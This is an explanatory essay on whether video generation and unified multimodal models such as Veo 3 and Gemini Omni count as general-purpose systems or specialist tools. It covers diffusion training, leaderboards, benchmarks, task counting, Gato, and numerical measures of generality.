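# Are multimodal and video generation models generally capable systems or task-specific tools?

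## The models in question and why their classification matters

A video generation model produces video from text, images or other video. The main customers are people who make advertisements, films and social media clips, so researchers at first judged these models by how good the footage looked and how closely it followed the request. Since 2025, some researchers have argued that the larger models can do much more than make footage.

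Veo 3, which Google announced in May 2025, is a useful example because people have used it in both ways. In June 2025 the director P.J. Accetturo used it to make a 30-second commercial for Kalshi, a prediction market, which ran during the NBA Finals. According to NPR's *An AI video ad is making a splash* (2025), he drafted the script with help from chatbots, then had Google's language model Gemini turn it into shot-by-shot prompts for Veo 3. The job took two days. Getting 15 usable clips took 300 to 400 generations, and the prompting cost less than $2,000. In October Google released its own Veo 3 commercial, about a stuffed turkey fleeing Thanksgiving, which 9to5Google's *This is Google’s first AI-generated TV ad* (2025) describes as made entirely with generative AI.

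In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind gave the same model, Veo 3, a different kind of task. They supplied a picture of a maze with a red circle at the start and a green circle at the goal, along with a written instruction to slide the red circle along the white path and stop on the green one. Veo 3 returned eight-second clips, and in some of them the circle reached the goal without crossing a wall. The team also had it outline objects, trace edges, recolour a fire hydrant and complete symmetrical patterns, and analysed 18,384 generated videos in all.

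From this case alone, Veo 3 could be a general-purpose model, meaning one that performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, or a specialist, meaning one built for one task or a narrow family of tasks, with some side effects that researchers have found ways to use. The commercial and the maze look like one task because Veo 3 turned a prompt into a plausible clip both times. They also look like distinct tasks, because a person who can shoot a commercial may be bad at mazes, and software that solves mazes usually can't make commercials.

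### How a text-to-video diffusion model works

Google's *Veo*, the technical report on Veo 3, calls diffusion the de facto standard for generating images, audio and video. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and it generates something new by applying that process to pure noise.

Raw video is too large for this to be practical. Eight seconds at 24 frames a second and 1280 by 720 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, come to about 530 million numbers. So developers first train an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a video into a much smaller array of numbers, called latents, and the decoder restores the video from them. Diffusion runs entirely on the latents.

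Training then goes as follows. Take a real video and compute its latents, *x*₀. Mix in random noise ε, in an amount set by a number *t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (only noise). In a common variant known as rectified flow, the mixture is

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t*ε.

A second network, usually a transformer (the architecture that language models also use), receives the noisy mixture, the value of *t* and an encoded caption of the video. Developers may train this network to predict the noise ε, the clean latents *x*₀, or the "velocity" *v* = ε − *x*₀, which points from the clean video towards the noise (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*). Rectified flow uses the velocity. Because the caption helps with the prediction, the network learns which words go with which sights and movements. Google used Gemini models to write captions for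 Veo 3's training videos at several levels of detail.

To generate a clip, the model starts at *t* = 1 with pure noise and the user's prompt in place of the caption. The network predicts the velocity, the program subtracts a small portion of it, and the two steps repeat until *t* reaches 0. The decoder then turns the finished latents into frames. Veo 3 denoises the soundtrack and picture latents together. A user may also supply an image, and in the maze test that image served as the first frame.

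Three details of how these models work and are trained matter for the argument about generality. In the standard design, the model generates the frames of a clip together over the denoising steps, rather than finishing the first second before starting on the next. The starting noise is random, so one prompt gives a different clip each time, and Accetturo could keep generating until he liked the result. The training objective does not include solving mazes. Of the classic perception tasks they tried, Wiedemer and colleagues name denoising as the only one that video models are explicitly trained to do.

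Google's programming interface for Veo also includes a language model, which rewrites the user's prompt before the video model receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues treat the two models as a single system, and they think the language model probably produced the solutions to some tasks, such as Sudoku.

### Four kinds of model

Video generators such as Veo, OpenAI's Sora, Kuaishou's Kling and ByteDance's Seedance take a prompt and return a clip rather than text. If such a model solves a maze, it can show the route only in the video it generates.

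A unified multimodal model both interprets and generates more than one kind of data. Google's Gemini Omni is a prominent example. Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for the first version, Gemini Omni Flash, published in May, lists text, images, audio and video as inputs and video with sound as the output. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview*, the developer documentation for a later version, also lists text as an output. The model does not yet generate every kind of data it accepts. The developer documentation lists images as input only, and Google's launch announcement, *Introducing Gemini Omni*, describes image and audio output as planned for later.

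Action-conditioned world models take actions as input and predict their consequences. An ordinary video generator makes a clip from a user's written prompt. Google's Genie, which the company advertises for generating and exploring interactive worlds, instead lets the user move around inside the scene and generates the view that results from each movement. In principle, a robot's control software could supply the actions instead of a person. Whether ordinary video generators also count as "world models" is disputed.

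Vision specialists analyse images or video and mostly do not generate content for people to watch. Segment Anything, a series of models from Meta, marks the exact region each object occupies, a task known as segmentation. The YOLO models detect objects, and the Depth Anything models estimate how far away each point in a scene is. These models are among the best tools for their jobs, and "specialist" is not a judgement of their quality. The field's vocabulary can mislead readers about how general they are. Wang and colleagues call Segment Anything and Depth Anything powerful foundation models, a phrase that often implies generality, but in the same sentence describe them as "fundamentally task-specific".

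These boundaries are not firm. Wang and colleagues further trained a video generator to estimate depth, segment objects and locate the joints of human bodies. The resulting model, GenCeption, does the work of several specialists. It keeps the generator's core network but produces its output in a single pass instead of by repeated denoising. Google's own labels do not settle the matter either. The model menu on Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page puts Veo and Genie under the heading "Specialized models" and Gemini Omni outside it, although DeepMind researchers had presented Veo 3 as a step towards generalist vision models. The menu is weak evidence about what a model can do, because its purpose is to help customers choose.

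### The leading video models in December 2026

The usual ranking comes from Arena (2026), a website where people compare the outputs of competing models. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that visitors vote blind between two videos and that the votes produce Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. On 1 December 2026, the text-to-video leaderboard covered 51 models and was based on 983,988 votes.

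| Place | Model | Developer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Google | 1,541 |
| 2 | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | Google | 1,514 |
| 3 | Gemini Omni Flash | Google | 1,511 |
| 4 | Kling 4.0 | Kuaishou | 1,505 |
| 5 | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | xAI | 1,487 |
| 6 | Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | 1,487 |
| 14 | Sora 2 Pro | OpenAI | 1,368 |
| 15 | Veo 3.1 | Google | 1,364 |

The gaps at the top are small. By the standard Elo formula, a 27-point lead means voters would prefer the first model to the second about 54% of the time. They would prefer it to Veo 3.1 about 73% of the time. Google announced the new leader on 5 November, with clips of up to 15 seconds and a price 30% lower (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). Seedance 2.0 held first place earlier in the year.

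Versions of a unified multimodal model hold the top three places in this table, so the most popular video generator at present does more than generate video. Its wider abilities may not be why its videos are better, since Google may simply have spent more on it. Much of the research on what video models can do besides making video used Veo 3, whose best-placed version now ranks 19th, so Veo 3's failures may be weak evidence about current models.

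The leading models still make mistakes even in video generation itself. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a November review of four recent Chinese models, reports creators' complaints that a character's face changes from one shot to the next and that Chinese text on shop signs comes out as gibberish.

### Four terms used in testing

Zero-shot use means a model performs a task from an instruction alone, with no training or worked examples for that task. For example, Wiedemer and colleagues got Veo 3 to segment images by asking for a video in which each object turns a different flat colour.

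Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on data chosen for particular tasks. GenCeption, for example, was fine-tuned mostly on synthetic videos.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring, so that different models' results can be compared. For example, *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators on 810 problems of 27 types, including mazes and knots to untie.

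Given ten attempts at each five-by-five maze, Veo 3 generated at least one clip showing a valid route for 78% of the mazes (its pass@10 score).

Pass@k is easy to misread because it rises quickly with the number of attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model with only a 14% chance on each attempt would reach 78% in ten. (Real mazes differ in difficulty, so this example doesn't estimate Veo 3's rate on a single attempt.) How useful a high pass@10 is depends on whether someone can easily pick out the good attempt. Accetturo could, and the tool worked well by his standards even though he kept only about one clip in every 20 to 27. A high pass@10 is much less useful for a robot that has to act on the first clip it receives.

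### What depends on the answer

The classification affects which tests people run. Blind votes between clips are a sensible test of a tool for making videos, but they don't show whether a model can segment an image. Testing whether a model is general requires tasks outside its usual work, and those tasks can rank models differently. MiniMax H3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, is 11th on Arena's board but came second among the nine video models in the main results of He and colleagues, with a score of 44.4 against 51.0 for Seedance 2.0. The comparison is rough because the two lists do not contain the same models or versions, but visual appeal and problem-solving are evidently different qualities.

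The classification also affects what a low score means. Veo 3's failures at mazes matter little if it is a specialist in footage, but they count against it if it is a candidate for generality, provided that they reflect a lack of ability. That is often hard to establish. A study by He and colleagues compared abstract drawings with realistic-looking versions of similar problems and found that the drawings more often made the video collapse or break the rules, probably because video models have seen far more natural footage than line art. Scoring rules can also produce low scores that reflect a developer's policy or a product's limits rather than the model's ability. *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reports on an October ranking by the testing group SuperCLUE in which some models, including Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash and Seedance 2.5, scored zero on any item that their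 content filters or length limits blocked.

Wiedemer and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, since a better prompt or starting image might bring out more. This is a reasonable way to treat any single failure, but it is risky as a general rule, because someone who can always blame the prompt never has to accept a result as evidence that the model isn't generally capable.

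A video generator's classification also partly determines its developer's legal duties. The European Union's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, and some American laws single out the most capable models.

The classification also affects which dangerous capabilities a company looks for. A company that sees its model as a tool for making clips will worry about obvious risks such as deepfakes, sexual images of real people and violent footage. It would probably not test for hacking or self-replication unless someone thought the model might have wider abilities. Google checked Veo 3 for both risks and found little evidence of either, partly because the model was still poor at rendering text.

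## What counts as one task and what makes a model general

People who regard video generators as tools can make a short argument for their view:

1. A text-to-video model does one thing, which is to turn a prompt into a clip.
2. A model that does one thing is a specialist.
3. So a text-to-video model is a specialist.

Some published classifications treat image and music generators as narrow. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) divides AI systems into narrow ones, which handle a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", and general ones. It classifies the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 as narrow, along with the spelling checker Grammarly. The policy paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) contrasts large language models with a model that only generates music, which has a much narrower range of uses.

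Both premises sound right, but the argument works only if "one thing" means the same in each of them.

### Language models also have one training objective

A language model does one thing too: it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In *Some intuitions about large language models*, the AI researcher Jason Wei explains why this simple objective teaches so much. Completing "The capital of Denmark is" takes factual knowledge. Completing "3 + 8 + 4 =" takes arithmetic, and completing "The word for 'pretty' in Spanish is" takes translation. Wei therefore calls next-word prediction on a large body of text "massively multi-task learning", and suggests thinking of the model's overall error as a weighted sum,

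*L* = *w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + *w*₃*L*₃ + …,

where each *L*ᵢ is the error on one small task and *w*ᵢ is that task's weight. The overall error can fall without every task improving. For example, the model's grammar may already be perfect while its arithmetic gets much better.

Training a model on a single objective doesn't necessarily make it a specialist. Otherwise every language model would be a specialist, including those that translate, write software and answer medical questions, and hardly anyone who calls video generators task-specific tools would accept that.

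Wei's reasoning also applies to video. A video model's training error is an average over many kinds of footage, and reducing it may require the model to learn how water pours, how people walk and how a pen leaves ink on paper. But this only shows that one objective *can* teach many tasks. If clips of people solving mazes are a tiny share of the training data, they contribute little to the average, so the error can fall a long way while the model stays bad at mazes.

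### Stating an answer and showing one

A defender of the tool view can accept all this and still argue that a video model's output limits the questions it can answer. Text can state almost any answer, including a diagnosis, a legal opinion, a computer program or a plain "no". Many answers, such as whether a contract is valid, can't be shown in video footage.

In *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) agree that text is better for high-level abstractions, but they point out that it leaves out much of the physical world that video can show, such as the exact movements of a person assembling furniture. They ask readers to imagine teaching someone to tie a knot using only words.

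Yang and colleagues also explain how video generation can serve several purposes. A video model represents *p*(*x*|*c*), the probability of a video *x* given some input *c*. If *c* is a written description, the result is ordinary footage. If *c* is a photograph of a workbench and an instruction, the video can serve as a plan for a robot. An existing video and an instruction produce an edited video, and a current frame and an action produce a prediction of what the action will do. One trained model can't necessarily handle all four uses, even though the same formula describes them. In most of the robotics work that Yang and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a separate video model for each robot.

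Video can also show writing and diagrams, so in principle a video model could express anything that text can. In *Thinking with Video*, Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) gave Sora 2 problems from standard tests for language models and asked for a video of the solution being written out, with a soundtrack giving only the final answer. On the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, the spoken answers were right 92% of the time and the written ones 67%, compared with 99% for GPT-5.

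Those scores are surprisingly good for a video generator, but the written working was much worse than the answers. The team examined 115 cases in which Sora 2 got both the spoken and the written answer right. Only 14% had fully correct working, and in 43% the working was unreadable or illogical. The team suspects that the solutions came from a prompt-rewriting language model like the one in Veo's interface. They couldn't turn off any rewriter inside Sora 2, but they could in Wan 2.5, a rival model. On simpler mathematics problems, Wan's written answers were right 78% of the time with the rewriter and 0% without it. Most video models also struggle to generate readable passages of text, according to *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025).

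Tong and colleagues also set 1,050 multiple-choice puzzles that involve judging points, lines and shapes by eye. Sora 2 was right 40% of the time when they took its answer from the frames, where it could draw, and 28% when they took it from the soundtrack. GPT-5, answering in text, was right 30% of the time. So the format matters, but text isn't the best format for every task, and what a format can express in theory is a poor guide to what a particular model can do with it.

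### Three ways to count tasks

The disagreement so far comes from counting tasks in different ways. The table applies three counting methods to a text-only language model, a text-to-video model and Gato, a DeepMind model that plays video games, captions images and controls a robot arm.

| Count by | Text-only language model | Text-to-video model | Gato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | One: predict the next token | One: remove noise | One: predict the next token |
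| Form of input and output | One: text to text | One: text to video | Several |
| What the user wants done | Very many | Disputed | Hundreds, many of them similar |

Counting by training objective gives the same answer for all three models, so it is no use for telling them apart.

Research on multimodal models often judges generality by the kinds of data a model handles. In *Generalist Multimodal AI*, Munikoti, Stewart and colleagues (2024) require a generalist multimodal model to handle several kinds, such as text, images, speech and sensor readings, and they list Gato as an example. This is a reasonable definition of a *multimodal* generalist, but it fails as a definition of generality because a text-only language model would count as less general than a program that only converts files between many formats.

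The remaining option is to count by what the user wants done. This is closest to what people usually mean by a task, but nobody agrees on where one task ends and the next begins. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) looks for a list of tasks that European regulators could use. One candidate is O*NET, a database of American occupations, which contains about 19,500 task statements but also groups work into about 300 broader activities. On the longer list, "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them are different tasks. The same problem arises with Veo 3. Wiedemer and colleagues tested it qualitatively on 62 tasks, but they also sort those tasks into four abilities: perceiving, modelling, manipulating and reasoning about the visual world.

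A total such as 62 therefore means little by itself. Comparing models on the same list of tasks is more informative, as is treating two tasks as distinct when a tool that is good at one is usually no help with the other. By that standard, outlining objects is a different task from making commercials, but making commercials for shoes and for cars counts as one task.

Video generators may be specialists, but the one-task argument doesn't prove it, because no single way of counting tasks makes both of its premises clearly true. If a task is a form of input and output, a text-to-video model does only one, but that doesn't make it a specialist. If a task is a user's purpose, a model that serves only one is certainly a specialist, but someone has to test whether video generators serve only one.

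### Five criteria for generality

Even a good count of tasks leaves out much of what people want to know about how general a model is. Uuk and colleagues considered four ways to identify a general-purpose system: how many tasks it can do, how well it does them, how adaptable it is, and whether abilities emerge as models grow. The five criteria below overlap with theirs.

- *Breadth* is the number and variety of purposes a model serves.
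- *Level of performance* is how well it serves them, compared with skilled people or with the best specialist software.
- *Success on unfamiliar tasks* is how well it does on tasks that its training did not cover.
- *Cost of adaptation* is the data, computing and human labour needed to make it do a new task.
- *Outside help* is how much of the work the user or another program supplies.

Breadth means little without a minimum level of performance. As Uuk and colleagues note, a crude autocomplete program could in theory write the rest of a complex report, but it would do so badly. Researchers disagree about where to set the minimum. Wiedemer and colleagues ran each of their 62 tasks 12 times and took any success rate above zero as a sign that Veo 3 has the ability. Morris and colleagues are stricter: a model that can write code but isn't reliably correct does not yet perform well enough for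 its generality to count. A model that succeeds once in 12 attempts has the ability by the looser standard and lacks it by the stricter one. (Formal scores, which combine breadth and performance in different ways, come later.)

Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so it is hard for them to establish that the model can do unfamiliar tasks. A test's designers may think a task is new when the model was trained on thousands of similar examples.

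People have long considered a system narrow if it takes a lot of work to adapt. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a narrow system as one that people typically need to reprogram or reconfigure after even a small change in its context or specification. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They propose that the field replace generality as its goal with adaptability, which includes how quickly a system learns new tasks. They argue that even humans are specialists, because evolution prepared people for a limited range of problems and the best human chess player is weak next to modern software. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that brains are extremely general, since they could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer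 that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

They may well be right that nothing is general in an absolute sense, but people would still need a word for comparing models, because a model that serves hundreds of purposes differs in an important way from one that only detects cars. Their paper also makes a useful distinction between what a model can do now and what it can learn to do, which can differ.

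Another program can contribute a lot to a model's results, as Wan 2.5 shows, and so can a user who finds a good prompt. Wiedemer and colleagues compared several prompts for the same symmetry puzzles. On a single attempt, Veo 3's success rate differed between the best and worst prompts by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and 64 for random patterns.

None of the five has a natural cut-off between specialists and general-purpose models. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for treating generality as binary and proposed five levels instead. Levels fit the evidence better, although a law or company policy may still need a cut-off.

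### A transcriber, a weather model and a chess engine

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, transcribes nearly a hundred languages. It was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, of which 117,000 hours covered 96 languages other than English and another 125,000 paired foreign speech with English translations, according to *A comparative analysis between Conformer-Transducer, Whisper, and wav2vec2* (2023). Covering the same languages would take dozens of people, so Whisper is very broad if each language counts as a task. But almost everything it does is turn speech into text. It handles unfamiliar recordings well, which is different from handling unfamiliar kinds of work. It is best described as a specialist with wide coverage, though that description is not exact, because *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) also credits it with significant performance at recognising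 emotion in speech.

A weather model might forecast temperature, wind and humidity at thousands of places. This is still one task, because the same physical process produces all the outputs and no user would think of each one as a separate job. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives weather data as an example of *narrow* training data. Farmers, airlines and power companies use forecasts for very different purposes, but this doesn't make the model general by the criterion of outside help. The model supplies the same forecast to everyone, and the farmer works out when to spray. A model that also planned the spraying and rerouted the aircraft would have a much better claim to generality.

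The chess case shows that a system's output format is separate from its purpose. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network of up to 270 million parameters on 10 million games. It reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. If someone attached a program that animated each move, the system would produce video, as Veo does, but it would gain no significant new ability because the animation program would supply the video.

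*Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (Deng, 2025) tested six video models on 15 chess positions in which one move wins the game. Sora 2 showed the winning move in 11 of them, and the other five models, including Veo 3, solved none. Sora 2 plays chess far worse than the network of Ruoss and colleagues, but its result is better evidence of generality, because OpenAI offers it as a video generator and it could also solve most of Deng's mazes. The evidence is still thin, because the result on 15 positions is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 92%, and a hidden prompt rewriter may have found some of the moves.

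### What Gato could transfer to new tasks

Gato is the best-documented case of a model whose breadth came directly from its training. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained it on 604 tasks, using the same weights for all of them. They converted words, image patches, button presses and robot joint movements into tokens, and trained a transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters to predict the text and the actions. Most of the action data came from specialist agents recorded during their own training, so Gato learned largely by imitation.

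Gato scored more than half as well as the relevant expert on over 450 of the 604 tasks. The total overstates how varied the tasks are, since 254 come from one collection of 3D environments, DM Lab, and 79 are Atari games. Gato also had help in the control tests, where the team by default first showed it part of a successful demonstration. Its breadth made it weaker at Atari. Gato beat the average human at 23 games, while a model of the same size that Reed and colleagues trained only on Atari did so at 44.

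To test whether this training helped with new tasks, the team withheld four tasks and retrained smaller versions of the model, with 364 million parameters. They had hoped to teach each new task by putting demonstrations in the prompt, but informative demonstrations were too long for Gato to process at once, so they fine-tuned the model on a limited number of them instead. They compared models that had first been trained on all the remaining data, only on related tasks, only on text and images, or not at all.

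On two tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and assembling an object with a simulated robot arm, training on all the data worked best. Training on text and images alone did not help with the pole and made the assembly results worse. On a DM Lab task that involved collecting apples, training on other DM Lab tasks was enough to approach the maximum score, so adding the remaining data brought no visible improvement. On the Atari game Boxing, the network without pretraining seemed to do better than every pretrained version. Reed and colleagues suggest that this was because Boxing looked too different from the rest of the data.

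The full-sized Gato did much better on a new task for a real robot. Its robot data showed only red blocks being stacked on blue ones, and the new task was to stack a blue block on a green one. After fine-tuning on some simulated demonstrations and 500 human ones, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes to collect, it succeeded 60% of the time. A model trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato's earlier training helped a lot, but the new task closely resembled one it had already learned.

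By the five criteria, Gato was broad and moderately competent, but its ability to take on unfamiliar work was patchy. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review by researchers in the field, likewise concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared framework. The case for Veo 3's generality is nearly the opposite. Its developers trained it to generate video, and the case rests on tasks that they say they never trained it to do. If that is correct, 62 such tasks are better evidence of generality than several hundred that a model was trained on.

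### Foundation models

*Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) describes how researchers after Gato began building on existing multimodal foundation models instead of training broad agents from scratch, which is expensive. One example is the Generalist Embodied Agent, which started from a multimodal language model. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) reports that it matched or nearly matched specialist systems on many benchmarks.

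The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). It means a model that developers train on broad data, generally using self-supervision at scale (the training task comes from the data itself and needs no human labels), and that people can then adapt to many different uses, for example by fine-tuning it. The paper's examples include the language model GPT-3 and the original DALL-E, an image generator. Morris and colleagues later classed DALL-E's successor, DALL-E 2, as narrow. The two classifications are compatible because the first is based on what people could build from a model and the second on what it could already do.

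Bommasani and colleagues rejected the name "general-purpose model". They thought it conveyed that one model can serve many tasks, but not that the model is unfinished and needs to be adapted. A video generator could therefore be a foundation model while the product customers use is a specialist. GenCeption, the vision model that Wang and colleagues made by retraining a video generator, supports calling the original generator a foundation model, but it doesn't show that the generator could do the same work before retraining.

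## Numerical measures of generality

Several research groups have proposed ways to score how general a model is, and these methods can give different results even in a very simple case. Suppose two models take the same tests in four domains, each scored out of 100. Model A scores 95, 5, 5 and 5, and Model B scores 30, 25, 30 and 25. Both average 27.5, but most people would call A a specialist and B a weak generalist.

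Whether a measure separates A from B depends partly on its formula and partly on what the tester knows besides these eight numbers. The simplest measure uses only the eight numbers. Others also require a comparison with people, the difficulty of each question, or a record of how the models were trained.

### Averaging a profile of abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built by analysing more than a century of human test results. It has ten parts: speed, vision, hearing, literacy, mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning about new problems, working memory, and the storage and retrieval of long-term memories.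 Each is worth 10 points out of 100, so the total is a plain average of the ten percentages *s*ᵢ:

AGI score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀) / 10.

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both got nothing for long-term memory storage.

If the four invented domains were the whole test, A and B would each score 27.5%, about the same as GPT-4. The total therefore doesn't distinguish a specialist from a weak generalist. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model could score 90% with no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total. The separate scores clearly show how A and B differ, but not which model is more general or by how much.

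Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. The proposed replacement uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

At *p* = 1, *M*ₚ is the ordinary average. At *p* = 0 it is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower the exponent, the more the weakest scores count. Fourati's final score is the average of *M*ₚ over all exponents from −1 to 1.

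| Way of combining the four scores | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Geometric mean | 10.4 | 27.4 |
| Harmonic mean | 6.6 | 27.3 |
| Fourati's score | 12.8 | 27.4 |
| Lowest domain | 5 | 25 |

B scores well ahead under every method except the ordinary average. Among real models, GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24% under Fourati's method. *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 a total of 57%.

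That drop is partly an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant, and the result depends heavily on its size. With the domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, a constant of one millionth of full marks gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 15%, while one hundredth gives about 39%. Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, since percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other.

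*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a system's worst result within each family of abilities instead of averaging across abilities. A system reaches a given level only if that result passes a threshold in every family. With a threshold of 20, B would qualify and A would not. With a threshold of 30, neither would. This rule is easy to understand and hard to game, but someone has to choose the thresholds.

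Under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, a video generator that can't answer in text fails most of the test. Some items specify the form of the answer. To test memory for films, for instance, the tester shows the model a film and later asks for answers in text. Generating images and video is worth 3 points in total, one each for simple images, complicated images and simple videos, so a model that made flawless pictures and footage but did nothing else would score 3%. It might get one more point for spatial scanning, which includes finding a path through a maze. The scheme applies the same rule to GPT-4, which got zero for visual and auditory processing because it could neither see nor hear.

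### Levels based on human performance

Morris and colleagues, whose division between narrow and general systems came up earlier, combine it with a scale of performance. Apart from a bottom level for things that are not AI, such as calculators, the scale has five levels:

- *Emerging*: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- *Competent*: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- *Expert*: at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
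- *Virtuoso*: at or above the 99th percentile.
- *Superhuman*: better than everyone.

A system can be rated at any of these levels as either narrow or general. To be rated as general at a given level, it must meet that level's standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

The scores alone don't place A and B on this grid, because they aren't percentiles. More than half of people may score above 95 on an easy test, and most experts may score below 30 on a very hard one. If the scores were percentiles among skilled adults, A would be an Expert narrow system because of its first domain. B would be at best an Emerging general system, because it is below the median in every domain. But A might also be an Emerging general system, if an unskilled person would do about as well as the 5th percentile of skilled adults. The Emerging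 level runs from unskilled performance to the median of skilled adults, which is too wide a range to separate A from B.

Real models also have both a general and a narrow rating. In 2023 Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI overall, but as Competent narrow AI for a few tasks such as short essays. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) mentions only the narrow rating and takes it to mean that current systems had not reached any level of AGI.

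The grid also can't yet serve as a test, because Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass, although they expect the share to be very high and probably below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, praises the framework for treating generality as a separate dimension, but criticises the incomplete link between percentiles and levels and the lack of a set procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. It also notes that those choices remain tied to Google DeepMind, which wrote the framework and develops Veo.

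Two other schemes refine the narrow-or-general split. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle category, "broad", for systems that handle diverse and complex tasks across several domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI agents on generality, along with autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. According to *Defining AI Agents*, the generality grade depends on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse they are. A middle category would suit a video generator that also outlines objects and solves some mazes, if it did those things well enough.

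*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed successor that Google DeepMind published in March 2026, lists ten faculties, which are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of people each system beats on each faculty. The tasks would be private so that developers can't train on them, and an outside party would check both the tasks and the results. The plan can't yet produce scores for real models because several faculties, including attention and learning, lack good tests.

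If the scores of A and B were percentiles in this sample, each model would be below the median in at least one domain, so Burnell and colleagues would class both as having significant cognitive weaknesses. Only the full profiles would show how different the two models are, as with the ten scores of Hendrycks and colleagues.

A video generator fits in the original grid as a narrow system. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw, though they thought it might be only Competent in practice, since many users struggle to write good prompts. A video generator that can't answer in text would fail as a general system. Under their rule, a tester can show that a system isn't an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, for whatever reason.

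### Success at each level of difficulty

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) call an agent fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, since an agent with limited resources can't solve everything. They use separate numbers for how high that level is and how consistently the agent reaches it.

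Let *ψ*(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that a model solves. Its *capability* is the area under this curve,

Ψ = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*.

A second integral gives extra weight to success on hard tasks:

*M* = ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h*.

These give the *spread*, *S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²), and *generality*, Γ = 1/*S*. If a model solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond, the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Failing easy tasks while solving hard ones increases the spread.

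To apply this to A and B, a tester needs to know how hard each question was. Suppose the questions in every domain range evenly in difficulty from 0 to 100, and each model solves everything up to its limit in that domain. Model A then solves all questions up to difficulty 5, a quarter of those between 5 and 95, and none above 95. Its capability is 27.5, its spread is 39.0 and its generality is 0.026. Model B solves everything up to 25 and half the questions between 25 and 30. Its capability is also 27.5, but its spread is 2.5 and its generality is 0.4, about 16 times that of A.

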